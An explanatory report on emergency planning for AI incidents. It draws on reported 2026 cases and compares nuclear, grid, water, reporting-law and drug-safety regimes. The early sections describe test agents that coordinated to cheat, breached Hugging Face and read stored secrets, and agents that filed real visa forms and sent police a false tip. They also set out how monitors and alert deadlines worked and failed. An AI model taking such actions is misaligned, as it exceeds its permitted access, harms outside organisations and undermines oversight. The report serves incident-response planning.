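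METR's investigation involved so much text that it had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found several errors in the AI analysts' work and expected that others remained. It saw no sign of deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have noticed any. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

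For emergency planning, the largest gap is the limited scope of METR's review. METR and OpenAI agreed that it would cover 26 June to 13 July, but METR looked almost entirely at 7 July onwards. They excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. METR's findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but they can't confirm OpenAI's account of how its staff responded.

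### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI describes its changes as additions to an existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan, so the lack of a plan was probably not the problem. The additions match the failures fairly closely. The company is defining which behaviour staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires, which might have changed the advice given on 27 June. It is naming the teams that must take part in a response, so that the people leading it hear what researchers have seen. It is also deciding who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

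OpenAI's most concrete change is a time limit for handling alerts. It now runs automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning and their actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the system pages responders at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, staff apparently needed a reason to stop a test.

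If the rule had applied on 19 July, responders would have paused the tests by about one o'clock, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. This assumes that someone would have answered the page and that the alert would have counted as severe, which is not certain. In August OpenAI was still building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answered a page.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had improved its monitors with hindsight from the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would perform in an unfamiliar one. In June, an alert did reach the right people, but they let the test continue.

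OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller ones. Some research had begun to resume under the new controls. The hacking test had stayed off after the July shutdown, and OpenAI did not automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking tests to restart. OpenAI was far more cautious than in early July, when the tests had resumed two days after it opened a security incident.

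### What critics still wanted to know

People began pressing for details within days of the admission. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called for "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. According to The Decoder, METR was also urging AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation.

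OpenAI's August report met only part of this demand. Forlini's main complaint in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) is that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it had given the agents and did not answer a question about it. Forlini also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, and noted that it lacked the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a conference.

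Some of these gaps are only partial. OpenAI's accompanying post quotes agents' messages, and METR describes the instructions in general terms, saying they told agents to use one specific weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The missing prompt matters to researchers who want to know why the agents cheated. For emergency planning, the more serious omission is that OpenAI has not explained who heard about the May observations or why on-call staff let the June test continue. It said in August that it was still reviewing those decisions.

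### Anthropic's visa applications

After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found that its models had broken into three organisations during the tests, and disclosed this on 30 July (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). In October it disclosed more incidents. These included agents filing 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's live website.

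Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the agents turned to the real site after their practice versions failed to load. In the OpenAI case, most of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. In both cases, agents looked for another way because a task could not be done as intended. Testing staff can watch for such tasks as an early sign, since a broken practice site is much easier to spot than a plot among agents.

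EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one visa application dated from May and 19 from August, and that officials had processed none of them when the problem came to light. Most of them therefore came after the Hugging Face attack had made headlines and Anthropic had published its own review. Knowing about one kind of escape evidently did not prevent a more mundane kind, in which an agent filled in a form.

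Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It withheld the agencies' names because some had asked it to, but the New York Times identified the State Department and the Philadelphia police, according to Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). An Anthropic model had sent the police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

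The government reacted more sharply than the harm alone would suggest. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported on 9 October that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force less than a week old, had told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and called this "not optional", according to Cross. Whether the law already required either company to report its incidents is a separate question.

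Hugging Face had to discover the attack itself, while Anthropic informed the agencies affected in its case. But in Anthropic's case, about five months passed between the first visa application and the public disclosure. OpenAI disclosed the attack a day after linking its agents to it, but about eight weeks after one of its teams had first seen an agent on the internet without permission.

Nobody has reported that a hospital, school or utility lost service in either case. The false tip came closest to disrupting a public service, since it could have wasted detectives' time. OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data or product availability, and only a small number of its staff had used the research model. Shutting that model down delayed research, but no hospital relied on it.

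## What emergency planning in critical infrastructure requires

OpenAI's responders took more than five hours to act on their alert of 19 July. The crew of a US nuclear power plant has 15 minutes to declare an emergency once the instruments show one, and another 15 to tell the state and local authorities. The law also requires electricity companies and water utilities to plan for emergencies, but nobody checks their plans as closely as those of nuclear plants.

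### Nuclear plants

The current nuclear rules grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Under 10 CFR 50.47 (eCFR, *Emergency plans*), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't license a new reactor to go beyond low-power testing until it finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. The regulation lists 16 standards, including round-the-clock staffing and medical care for contaminated people. The NRC assesses the plant's own plan, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses the state and local plans for the surrounding area.

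Plant staff sort emergencies into four classes, which NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines by what has happened and what should follow.

| Class | What has happened | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Something could reduce the plant's safety or points to a security threat. | Operations staff stand ready and begin handling information systematically. |
| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially, or could. Any release should be far below the federal levels for protecting the public. | Emergency staff get ready, and outside authorities receive the plant's current status. |
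| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will. Any release beyond the site boundary should stay below those levels. | Staff open the response centres, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation personnel take up their posts. |
| General emergency | The core has suffered substantial damage or soon will, or staff have lost physical control of the plant. | Authorities begin protective actions that they chose in advance. |

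The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50* requires each nuclear plant to have a set of emergency action levels, which are readings or events that oblige the crew to declare a particular class of emergency. The crew therefore doesn't have to judge how serious the situation feels. The levels include radiation measurements, but also earlier signs such as the pressure inside the containment building and the response of the emergency cooling system. The company agrees the first set with state and local authorities, the NRC approves it, and the company reviews it with those authorities every year. They can therefore debate the thresholds long before a crew has to apply them.

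The crew has 15 minutes to declare an emergency, starting when the readings are available to them, even if no one has understood the readings yet. The crew may not use that time to try to fix the fault and so avoid declaring one. Urgent repairs can continue, as long as they don't delay the declaration until it is too late for the authorities to protect people.

Government officials, not the company, decide whether to sound the public alarm. The alarm system should then reach people within about ten miles in roughly 15 minutes. If every step takes the full time allowed, the warning reaches residents about 45 minutes after the reading, plus the time officials take to decide.

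Some of the more routine requirements in Appendix E address problems that OpenAI had in July. A plant must show that staff with emergency duties on each shift have no other work that would interfere. It must test its communications with neighbouring governments every month. It must also write down, in advance, the criteria for resuming operation after an accident, which guards against a restart as hasty as OpenAI's in early July.

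Every two years the plant rehearses its own plan, and the state and local authorities rehearse theirs. The company sends the NRC the scenario at least 60 days ahead but has to design it so that participants can't just act on what they expect to come next. Over eight years the scenarios must include an attack on the site, an accident that starts in or quickly reaches one of the top two classes, and an event with little or no release. The last presumably tests whether people overreact. Each exercise ends with a formal critique, and the company must correct any weakness identified in it. If the NRC can't conclude from the exercise that the plan would work, the plant has to hold another.

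Crews get little other practice at the higher emergency classes. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, counted 29 unusual events, three alerts and nothing more serious for 2013.

The NRC has made some emergency planning rules stricter and others more flexible. *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (NRC, 2011) made some voluntary protective measures compulsory. In July 2026, the NRC proposed more flexible planning zones, fitted to each plant's design, and performance-based planning for every type of reactor (NRC, 2026). Under performance-based planning, a company demonstrates that it can carry out the response instead of meeting each detailed standard. A separate rule for small and advanced reactors, listed in the NRC's *Regulations, Guidance, and Generic Communications*, already takes this approach. The July proposal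 was not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change that the NRC had completed under the presidential order that covers both.

### The electricity grid

NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, covers computer attacks in its CIP-008 standard. Version 6, which took effect in 2021, requires operators of the more important control systems to keep a written plan for identifying, classifying and responding to cybersecurity incidents, with roles for named groups or individuals. They must test the plan at least once every 15 months, either through a tabletop discussion or by responding to a real incident. Within 90 days of a test, they must record what they learned and update the plan. NERC's *CIP-008-7* (2024) is the final draft of a successor.

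An operator must tell the industry's information-sharing centre and the federal government within one hour of determining that it has had a reportable incident. For an attempted break-in, the deadline is the end of the next day.

An earlier version of the standard required operators to report only incidents that had compromised or disrupted a task needed to keep the grid reliable, and in 2016 the industry reported none. In *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told NERC to also require reports of attempts to compromise the electronic perimeter around control systems, because such attempts might help someone do harm later. Similarly, if an AI regulator requires reports only of completed harm and receives none, it can't tell whether the industry is safe or the definition is too narrow.

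CIP-008 is about intrusion, so it would probably not apply if a shared forecasting model badly underestimated demand during a heatwave and nobody had broken in. A separate NERC standard requires operators to plan for a shortage of power, whatever the cause. That kind of plan may be more useful for AI failures, because operators can start shedding load or buying emergency power without knowing whether the model was faulty, hacked or wrong by chance.

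### Drinking water

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to review their risk and resilience assessments every five years. The assessment must cover computers and other automated systems as well as pipes and treatment works, so it should include an AI agent that adjusts pumps. Within six months of certifying the assessment, the utility must prepare or revise an emergency response plan that reflects the findings. The plan must include strategies and resources for physical security and cybersecurity, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's fact sheet, EPA (2023). It must also describe ways to reduce the effect of an attack or natural disaster on the water supply, such as using an alternative source.

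The EPA's deadlines for the current round depend on the size of the water system. Systems serving at least 100,000 people had to certify their assessments by March 2025, and the smallest covered systems by June 2026. The last emergency plans of the round are therefore due at the end of December 2026.

EPA's *New Risk Assessment and Emergency Response Plan Requirements for Community Water Systems* (2019) explains that a utility sends the agency a certification that it has done the work, rather than the plan itself. The law prescribes no standard, method or tool, and *EPA Resources*, from the water industry's security information centre, WaterISAC, notes that each utility is responsible for covering everything the law lists. The law doesn't require an exercise either, so a utility could meet the deadline with an untested plan that nobody outside the company has read.

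Systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer don't have to certify anything, although they are probably the least able to fend off an attack.

### Reporting deadlines in Europe and the United States

Three broader laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services, DORA is its regulation on digital resilience in finance, and CIRCIA is a US law on critical infrastructure.

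| Law | Who reports | First report | Later reports | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Larger organisations in energy, water, health and other sectors | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware; final report a month after that notification | Works through national laws, which were due in October 2024 |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Update within 72 hours of the first report; final report within a month of the update | In application since January 2025 |
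| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organisations that the final rule will define | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident occurred; within 24 hours of paying a ransom | Supplements when substantial new information emerges | Reporting duty not yet in force |

In April 2024, CISA proposed a rule to implement CIRCIA, but it missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though other laws and regulators impose separate reporting requirements.

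Those duties overlap, so a utility may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. Many commenters on the CIRCIA proposal asked for closer alignment. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quoted the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. The overlap matters in an emergency because the people who understand the fault often have to fill in the forms as well.

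The laws also differ on what counts as an incident. The EU definitions include failures with no attacker, so a bad model update that took down a hospital's systems could qualify under NIS2. CIRCIA mainly covers unauthorised interference and would probably not apply. Schools are covered less consistently. NIS2 lets each member state decide whether to include them, while CISA's 2024 proposal covered larger school districts.

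None of these deadlines would be short enough for the hospitals in the hypothetical tenfold-dose case. A report after 24 hours can help an authority see a pattern across a country, but by then nurses would have given several more rounds of medication. Wards would need to be warned within a time closer to the nuclear deadline.

### Do the plans work?

Good evidence on whether emergency plans work is scarce, because severe emergencies are rare and nobody can rerun one without the plan. One of the better cases for rehearsal is the response to the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. The bombing killed three people at the scene and injured more than 260, but everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. Boston's hospitals and emergency services had practised together for mass-casualty attacks in the years before, and ambulance crews spread the wounded among several trauma centres so that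 none was overwhelmed.

Practice probably helped, but the city was also lucky. A medical tent already stood near the finish line, major hospitals were close by, and the bombs went off around a shift change, when extra staff were on hand.

Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan had an emergency plan, regular drills and a purpose-built response centre about five kilometres from the plant. The earthquake cut the centre's power and communications, and the building had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, so officials abandoned it within days. The planners had not prepared for an earthquake and a nuclear accident together. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by coordinating its response through tools that run on the failing model. Hugging Face had a milder version of this problem in July, when the commercial models it tried to use for its investigation refused its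 requests.

Dozens of elderly patients died during or soon after the rushed evacuation of hospitals and care homes near Fukushima, so the evacuation itself caused some of the harm. PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will consider a rule to make protective actions in a general emergency likely to do more good than harm, and that it acknowledges studies linking long displacement to extra deaths among vulnerable people. Suddenly withdrawing a model from a hundred hospitals could involve a similar trade-off.

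Federal inspectors found that more than 70 per cent of the water systems they visited between September 2023 and May 2024 did not fully comply with the act's requirements. The inspectors did not choose those systems at random, so the national rate of non-compliance may be lower. The figure still suggests that a utility's own certification is weak evidence of a sound plan, which is a reason for caution when an AI developer says it has one.

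### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares the regimes for nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure. In all three, organisations commit in advance to notify one another, use compatible procedures, and have a standing place to coordinate. These practices don't depend on reactor physics, so an AI developer could prepare in similar ways. It could set emergency classes in advance (researchers have already proposed severity scales for AI), name the person on each shift who can declare one, and rehearse with hospitals every two years.

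Other parts of the nuclear regime depend on the reactor having a fixed location. Planners can draw a 10-mile circle for airborne radiation and a 50-mile one for contaminated food, count the residents and estimate how long they would take to leave. They have to update that estimate if population growth lengthens the evacuation by 25 per cent or 30 minutes, whichever is less. By contrast, an AI developer whose model reaches hospitals through a software supplier may not have a list of those hospitals.

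Reactor engineers understand the physics well enough to know what a rise in containment pressure means, but no equivalent gauge warns staff before a language model starts recommending wrong doses. Mengesha adds that AI harms often lack clear boundaries. For example, if a model copies itself out of a laboratory but can't improve itself further, staff have no agreed way to classify the event. Older industries built their institutions by learning slowly from accidents, but the time available to respond to AI incidents may be too short for that.

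The NRC can refuse to let a reactor operate if its emergency plan is inadequate, whereas a US developer needs no comparable statutory licence to run a model. If local governments refuse to take part in nuclear planning, the rules let the company compensate with its own measures, and the NRC may presume that officials would generally follow the company's plan in a real accident. A developer would have little reason to presume that a hospital would follow a plan it had never heard of.

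Emergency planning in cybersecurity and finance weakens these objections, because it covers hazards that move and change. Malicious software has no fixed site, so CIP-008 organises the plan around the control systems that need protection and the people who must act. DORA requires financial firms selected by regulators to undergo simulated attacks, normally at least every three years. Testers base the attacks on intelligence about current attackers, so the scenarios change with the threat.

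Finance also has experience with failures that spread between institutions. Before 2008, regulators focused on whether each bank was sound and paid too little attention to risks that many banks shared. Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that AI oversight has the same gap, since developers and evaluators mostly examine one model at a time. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards might work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its review.

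Mehta's remedy is to tie safeguards to a running estimate of how much damage a model could do, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. The estimate multiplies three quantities:

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR stands for effective compute-at-risk. C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach, the share of systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the industry. If a supplier built a model into hospital software and R rose from 0.02 to 0.5, the score would rise 25-fold even if the model did not change. A higher score would bring tighter network isolation, more audits and slower deployment. Requirements would also tighten whenever capabilities across the industry rose quickly, and Mehta would measure that rise over weeks or a few quarters instead of the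 years that banking regulators use.

The proposal covers models that developers use internally, but the July intrusion suggests it could score some of them too low. An isolated model scores close to zero because its reach is close to zero, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated. Mehta anticipates this problem and sets a small minimum for the reach of any highly capable model, but that minimum might still have been far too low for agents that broke into another company.

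The scheme's measurements are also much less certain than a bank's accounts. Regulators argue about how to weight a loan's risk, but they can count the money. Mehta calls some of the scheme's weights illustrative placeholders, and nobody has yet shown that its scores predict harm. Finance is therefore better evidence that regulators can plan for a changing hazard than that they could set the right numbers for frontier AI.

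Mengesha's own proposal needs less measurement. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each tell a public authority what they would do in the same set of scenarios, and what would trigger each action. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. It might find that a developer planned to switch every hospital to an older model within ten minutes, while the hospitals planned to keep using the tool until their supplier telephoned. Mengesha expects companies to resist such commitments, because publishing a trigger reduces their freedom to decide later. One suggested answer is to have each company post a bond that it would forfeit if it failed to act on its own trigger.

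## How drug makers plan for harm found after release

Emergency plans for reactors and power grids mostly start from an event people notice within minutes. Drug companies also have to plan for harm that nobody notices for years, so their methods are a better guide to planning for an AI tutor that teaches a mistake, or a clinical tool whose advice is slightly worse than it looks. A company typically tests a new medicine on a few thousand people before regulators approve it. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of including no case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) therefore approve drugs knowing that some dangers will emerge later, and the law requires companies to keep looking for them.

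### What companies must report

eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the US reporting rule, defines an adverse drug experience as any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related", so nobody has to establish the cause before reporting. The definition includes overdoses and a drug's failure to work.

A company must report a serious and unexpected event to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first hearing of it. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, or lists only a milder version. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. Most other events go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annual. If a company fails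 to keep records or report, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval.

Under the same rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may still deny that it did. This probably makes early reporting easier, since a company's lawyers have less reason to delay a report until someone has established the cause.

In the EU, companies have 15 days to report serious suspected reactions, whether or not the label mentions them, and 90 days to report non-serious ones. The reports go into EudraVigilance, the EMA's database. The EMA's *2024 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* describes collecting and analysing these reports as a central part of the EU's safety monitoring, and stresses the role of patients and health professionals.

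A company that applies to sell a new medicine in the EU must submit a risk management plan. The plan lists the known risks, the suspected risks and the groups the company knows too little about, such as pregnant women. It also describes how the company will study each gap and limit harm in the meantime. An AI developer could write a similar list before releasing a model to hospitals.

Fifteen days would be far too slow for the hypothetical tenfold doses, but the deadline suits harm that emerges one case at a time.

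### Finding a signal in the reports

Analysts look for an event that makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one product. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which they calculate from four counts. In this invented example, the database holds 2,000 reports on one drug and 20,000 on all other drugs.

| | Reports of the event | Reports of anything else | All reports |
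|---|---|---|---|
| The product | a = 40 | b = 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other products | c = 100 | d = 19,900 | 20,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (40/2,000) / (100/20,000) = 0.02 / 0.005 = 4

The event makes up 2 per cent of the reports on this product and 0.5 per cent of the reports on the others, a ratio of 4. If the product were like the rest, analysts would expect about 10 reports of the event instead of 40. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.8 to 5.8, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Under one common rule of thumb, analysts flag a product when there are at least three reports of the event, the ratio is at least 2 and a statistical test makes chance unlikely.

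A ratio of 4 is a reason to investigate. It doesn't show that the drug quadruples anyone's risk, or even that the drug causes the event, because it is calculated from reports, not from the number of people who took the drug. Forty cases would be four in a million if 10 million people took the drug and four in a thousand if 10,000 did, but the ratio would be the same. The people who take this drug may also have been sicker to begin with, or a newspaper story may have prompted doctors to report something they would otherwise have ignored.

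The ratio can also fall even though patients are no safer. Suppose another story prompted 2,000 extra reports of nausea on the same product. The original event would then account for 40 of 4,000 reports, and the ratio would drop to 2. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains that the expected count comes from the other reports in the database, so anything that distorts those reports distorts the result.

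Investigators next read the individual cases. The US report form has fields for whether the problem eased when the patient stopped taking the drug, whether it came back when they restarted, and the lot number, in case only one batch is bad. If they still suspect the drug, researchers compare people who took it with similar people who didn't, using medical records or a new trial.

The screening seems to help. EMA retrospectively applied the ratio to reports from September 2003 to March 2007, to see whether it would have flagged side effects before regulators began investigating them. PharmTech's *EMA database aids safety monitoring* reported that it could have done so in about 54 per cent of the clinically important cases. That is a good result for such a simple calculation, but the ratio would have given no early warning in nearly half the cases.

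### Vioxx

The method is weakest when many patients would suffer the same harm without the drug. The best-known example is Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in May 1999. Its main attraction was that it was easier on the stomach than older drugs.

A large trial called VIGOR gave the first strong warning in 2000. It compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The journal article that November reported only 17 of the 20. Because no patients took a placebo, the trial could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation. It added information about the heart findings to the drug's label in April 2002 and continued to sell the drug.

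A trial called APPROVe settled the matter, although Merck had designed it to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. This time, 2,586 patients took either Vioxx or a placebo. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on the placebo, which is 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patients a year. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

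In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the risks seen in trials to the number of people who had taken the drug, so the range is a rough estimate, not a count of identified patients.

So much harm could go unnoticed because it was spread across many patients. In APPROVe, the extra risk was 0.72 events per 100 patients a year. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients on Vioxx would have seen one extra case about every seven years. These cases were mostly among older people, who often have heart attacks anyway, so few doctors would have thought to report them.

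But the way people interpreted the evidence also contributed to the delay. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials in a 2004 *Lancet* paper and concluded that the evidence against Vioxx was already strong enough by the end of 2000. If they were right, interpretation caused most of the delay. The naproxen theory was plausible and convenient for Merck, and nobody had agreed beforehand on how many extra heart attacks would be enough to stop sales. OpenAI's staff may have made a similar mistake with the alert of June 2026.

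### Restrictions, recalls and shortages

In 2007, partly in response to Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA the power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for a drug with serious safety concerns. One example in the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* is Zyprexa Relprevv, a long-acting injection for schizophrenia that can cause sudden heavy sedation or delirium. Only certified facilities may give it, and staff must watch the patient for at least three hours afterwards. This lets patients who need the drug get it in a place equipped to deal with its worst effect.

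Some REMS are less demanding. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, a 2015 article for family doctors, counted about 75 programmes in late 2014, and nearly half consisted only of information such as letters and fact sheets. RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook for regulatory specialists, argues for this flexibility because a regulator can adjust a restriction more easily than it can take a product off the market.

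Restrictions can also outlast their usefulness. The antipsychotic clozapine can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection, so its REMS required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol and submit blood counts before a pharmacy could dispense it. The FDA ended the programme in June 2025 because studies covering 20 years of data suggested that doctors now understood the danger better, and because patients and carers had told an FDA hearing that the paperwork could keep people from getting the drug (FDA, 2025). The danger remains, and the FDA still recommends the blood tests. A hospital restriction on an AI tool would need the same kind of review, or staff might still be filling in forms long after the fault had gone.

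If a product is defective, the company may have to recall it. FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* sorts recalls into three classes by the danger to health, and FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry* describes how far down the supply chain each class of recall usually goes.

| Class | Danger | Usual reach |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Patients |
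| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Pharmacies and other retailers |
| III | Harm is unlikely, as with a minor labelling error | Wholesalers |

Patients can generally keep taking a medicine in a class II or III recall, because stopping suddenly is sometimes more dangerous than the defect.

The FDA can order recalls of most foods, medical devices, tobacco, controlled substances such as opioids, and biological products such as vaccines, according to the July 2021 edition of its *Regulatory Procedures Manual*. Ordinary medicines are not on the list, so the agency can only ask companies to recall them. Companies have good reason to agree, since the FDA generally has enough evidence for a seizure or a court injunction before it makes a formal request. Merck, for example, withdrew Vioxx itself. A bill introduced in March 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives'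 *H. R. 7980* (2026), would extend the FDA's power to order recalls of controlled substances to all drugs.

That power has a safeguard that AI regulators could copy. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may not order a recall of a controlled substance if it finds that a recall would endanger health more than leaving the drug in use. The law also requires the order to come from the head of the FDA's drug centre or someone more senior.

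Like drug makers, AI developers may not know who their final users are. The drug recall procedure partly solves this problem. A drug company notifies its direct customers and tells them to notify theirs, and so on down the chain. The company identifies the product precisely in each notice and asks every recipient to reply, even those with none in stock, so that no one assumes a recipient who hasn't replied is unaffected. An AI developer could put the same duty to notify customers and reply into its contracts with software suppliers, and then count the hospitals that had not answered.

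A recall can itself leave patients without treatment. FDA's *Risk Management Plans to Mitigate the Potential for Drug Shortages* (2022), a draft guidance document, names market withdrawals among the causes of shortages, along with poor quality, natural disasters and bad forecasts of demand. Since 2020 the law has required makers of certain important drugs to keep a plan that identifies the risks to supply at each factory. (The FDA calls this a risk management plan too, though it has little in common with the EU document of that name.)

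The U.S. Code's *Discontinuance or interruption in the production of life-saving drugs* also requires makers of drugs that sustain life or treat debilitating conditions to tell the FDA six months before they stop or interrupt production, or as soon as practicable. A planned EU regulation would require companies to give six months' notice of any supply interruption they expect to last more than two weeks, and to keep an up-to-date shortage prevention plan, according to CMS's *Avoiding supply shortages under the EU pharma package*. In May, Sidley wrote in *EU Pharma Package* (2026) that it expected the agreed text to become law soon.

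It is hard to tell how much the US plans have achieved. The number of new shortages fell sharply after 2011, but that was years before companies were required to plan. It has stayed roughly level since 2018, while individual shortages have lasted longer. Who should do the planning has also been disputed. BIO (2022), a trade association for biotechnology companies, objected that the FDA's draft defined manufacturers so broadly that it might include firms at any step of production. An AI rule would face the same difficulty with cloud providers and software suppliers.

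An AI developer can realistically give six months' notice when it retires an old model on schedule, but it cannot when it has to withdraw a faulty model immediately.

### Applying the method to clinics and classrooms

The FDA already regulates some clinical AI as a medical device. It usually does not regulate a general chatbot that a doctor consults or an AI tutor that a school buys. But the arithmetic would work on any large collection of reports.

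Suppose hospitals sent their complaints about note-drafting tools to a shared database, and missing allergies accounted for 18 of the 600 reports on one tool (3 per cent) and 80 of the 8,000 on the rest (1 per cent). An analyst could see that the ratio was 3, even if few hospitals had seen more than one case. The analyst could then compare the drafts with recordings of the consultations to look for the cause. The tool might be dropping allergies, or it might be the only one that reminds doctors to check them, which could raise its ratio because doctors would notice and report more omissions.

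Faults are harder to detect in schools, because pupils can't report a mistake that they have learned as the right answer. The closer comparison is Vioxx, because poor test results, like heart attacks, are common and have many other possible causes. If 30 per cent of pupils normally get a question on negative numbers wrong, and a faulty tutor raises that to 36 per cent, a teacher with a class of 25 will see about nine wrong answers instead of seven or eight, which no teacher would notice. With 1,000 pupils using the tutor and 1,000 not using it, the gap would be 360 wrong answers against 300, and chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons. A trial that assigned whole classes would need more pupils, because classmates tend to get similar results. A school district that introduced the tutor in half its schools a term early, and gave all pupils the same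 closed-book test, could find the fault within that term.

Hospitals could also search for harm without waiting for reports, as the FDA now does. Through its Sentinel system, the FDA sends a query to insurers and health care organisations, which run it on their own records and return summary results, so patients' files stay where they are. Hospitals could use a similar network to check whether bleeding became more common in those that had switched to a new model. Each hospital would first have to find out and record which model its tools were using.

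### Where drugs and AI models differ

A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, while a developer may change an AI model several times a year. Counting reports on all versions together can hide a fault in one of them. Suppose the 2,000 reports on a product are spread evenly over ten versions of a model, and only one version is faulty. The event appears in eight of the 200 reports on that version and one of the 200 on each of the other nine, which makes 17 of the 2,000 overall. Against a background of 0.5 per cent, the faulty version has a ratio of 8, but the product as a whole has a ratio of 1.7, which is too low to raise a flag under the usual rule. Reports on AI would therefore need to record the version, much as drug reports record the lot number.

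Approval also works less well for products that change often. Since 2022, US law has let device makers ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, so that updates within the plan don't each need new permission. This helps a company that knows roughly how its software will change, but it would be much less useful for a new frontier model, because the developer discovers the model's abilities partly by testing it.

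A drug has a short list of approved uses, though doctors may prescribe it for others. People use the same AI model to draft prescriptions, mark essays and write software, so analysts would learn little from comparing all the reports on one model with all the reports on another. If pupils mostly used the first and doctors the second, the second would have far more reports of wrong doses simply because doctors were using it. Analysts would have to compare models within a single task, which would leave them with fewer reports.

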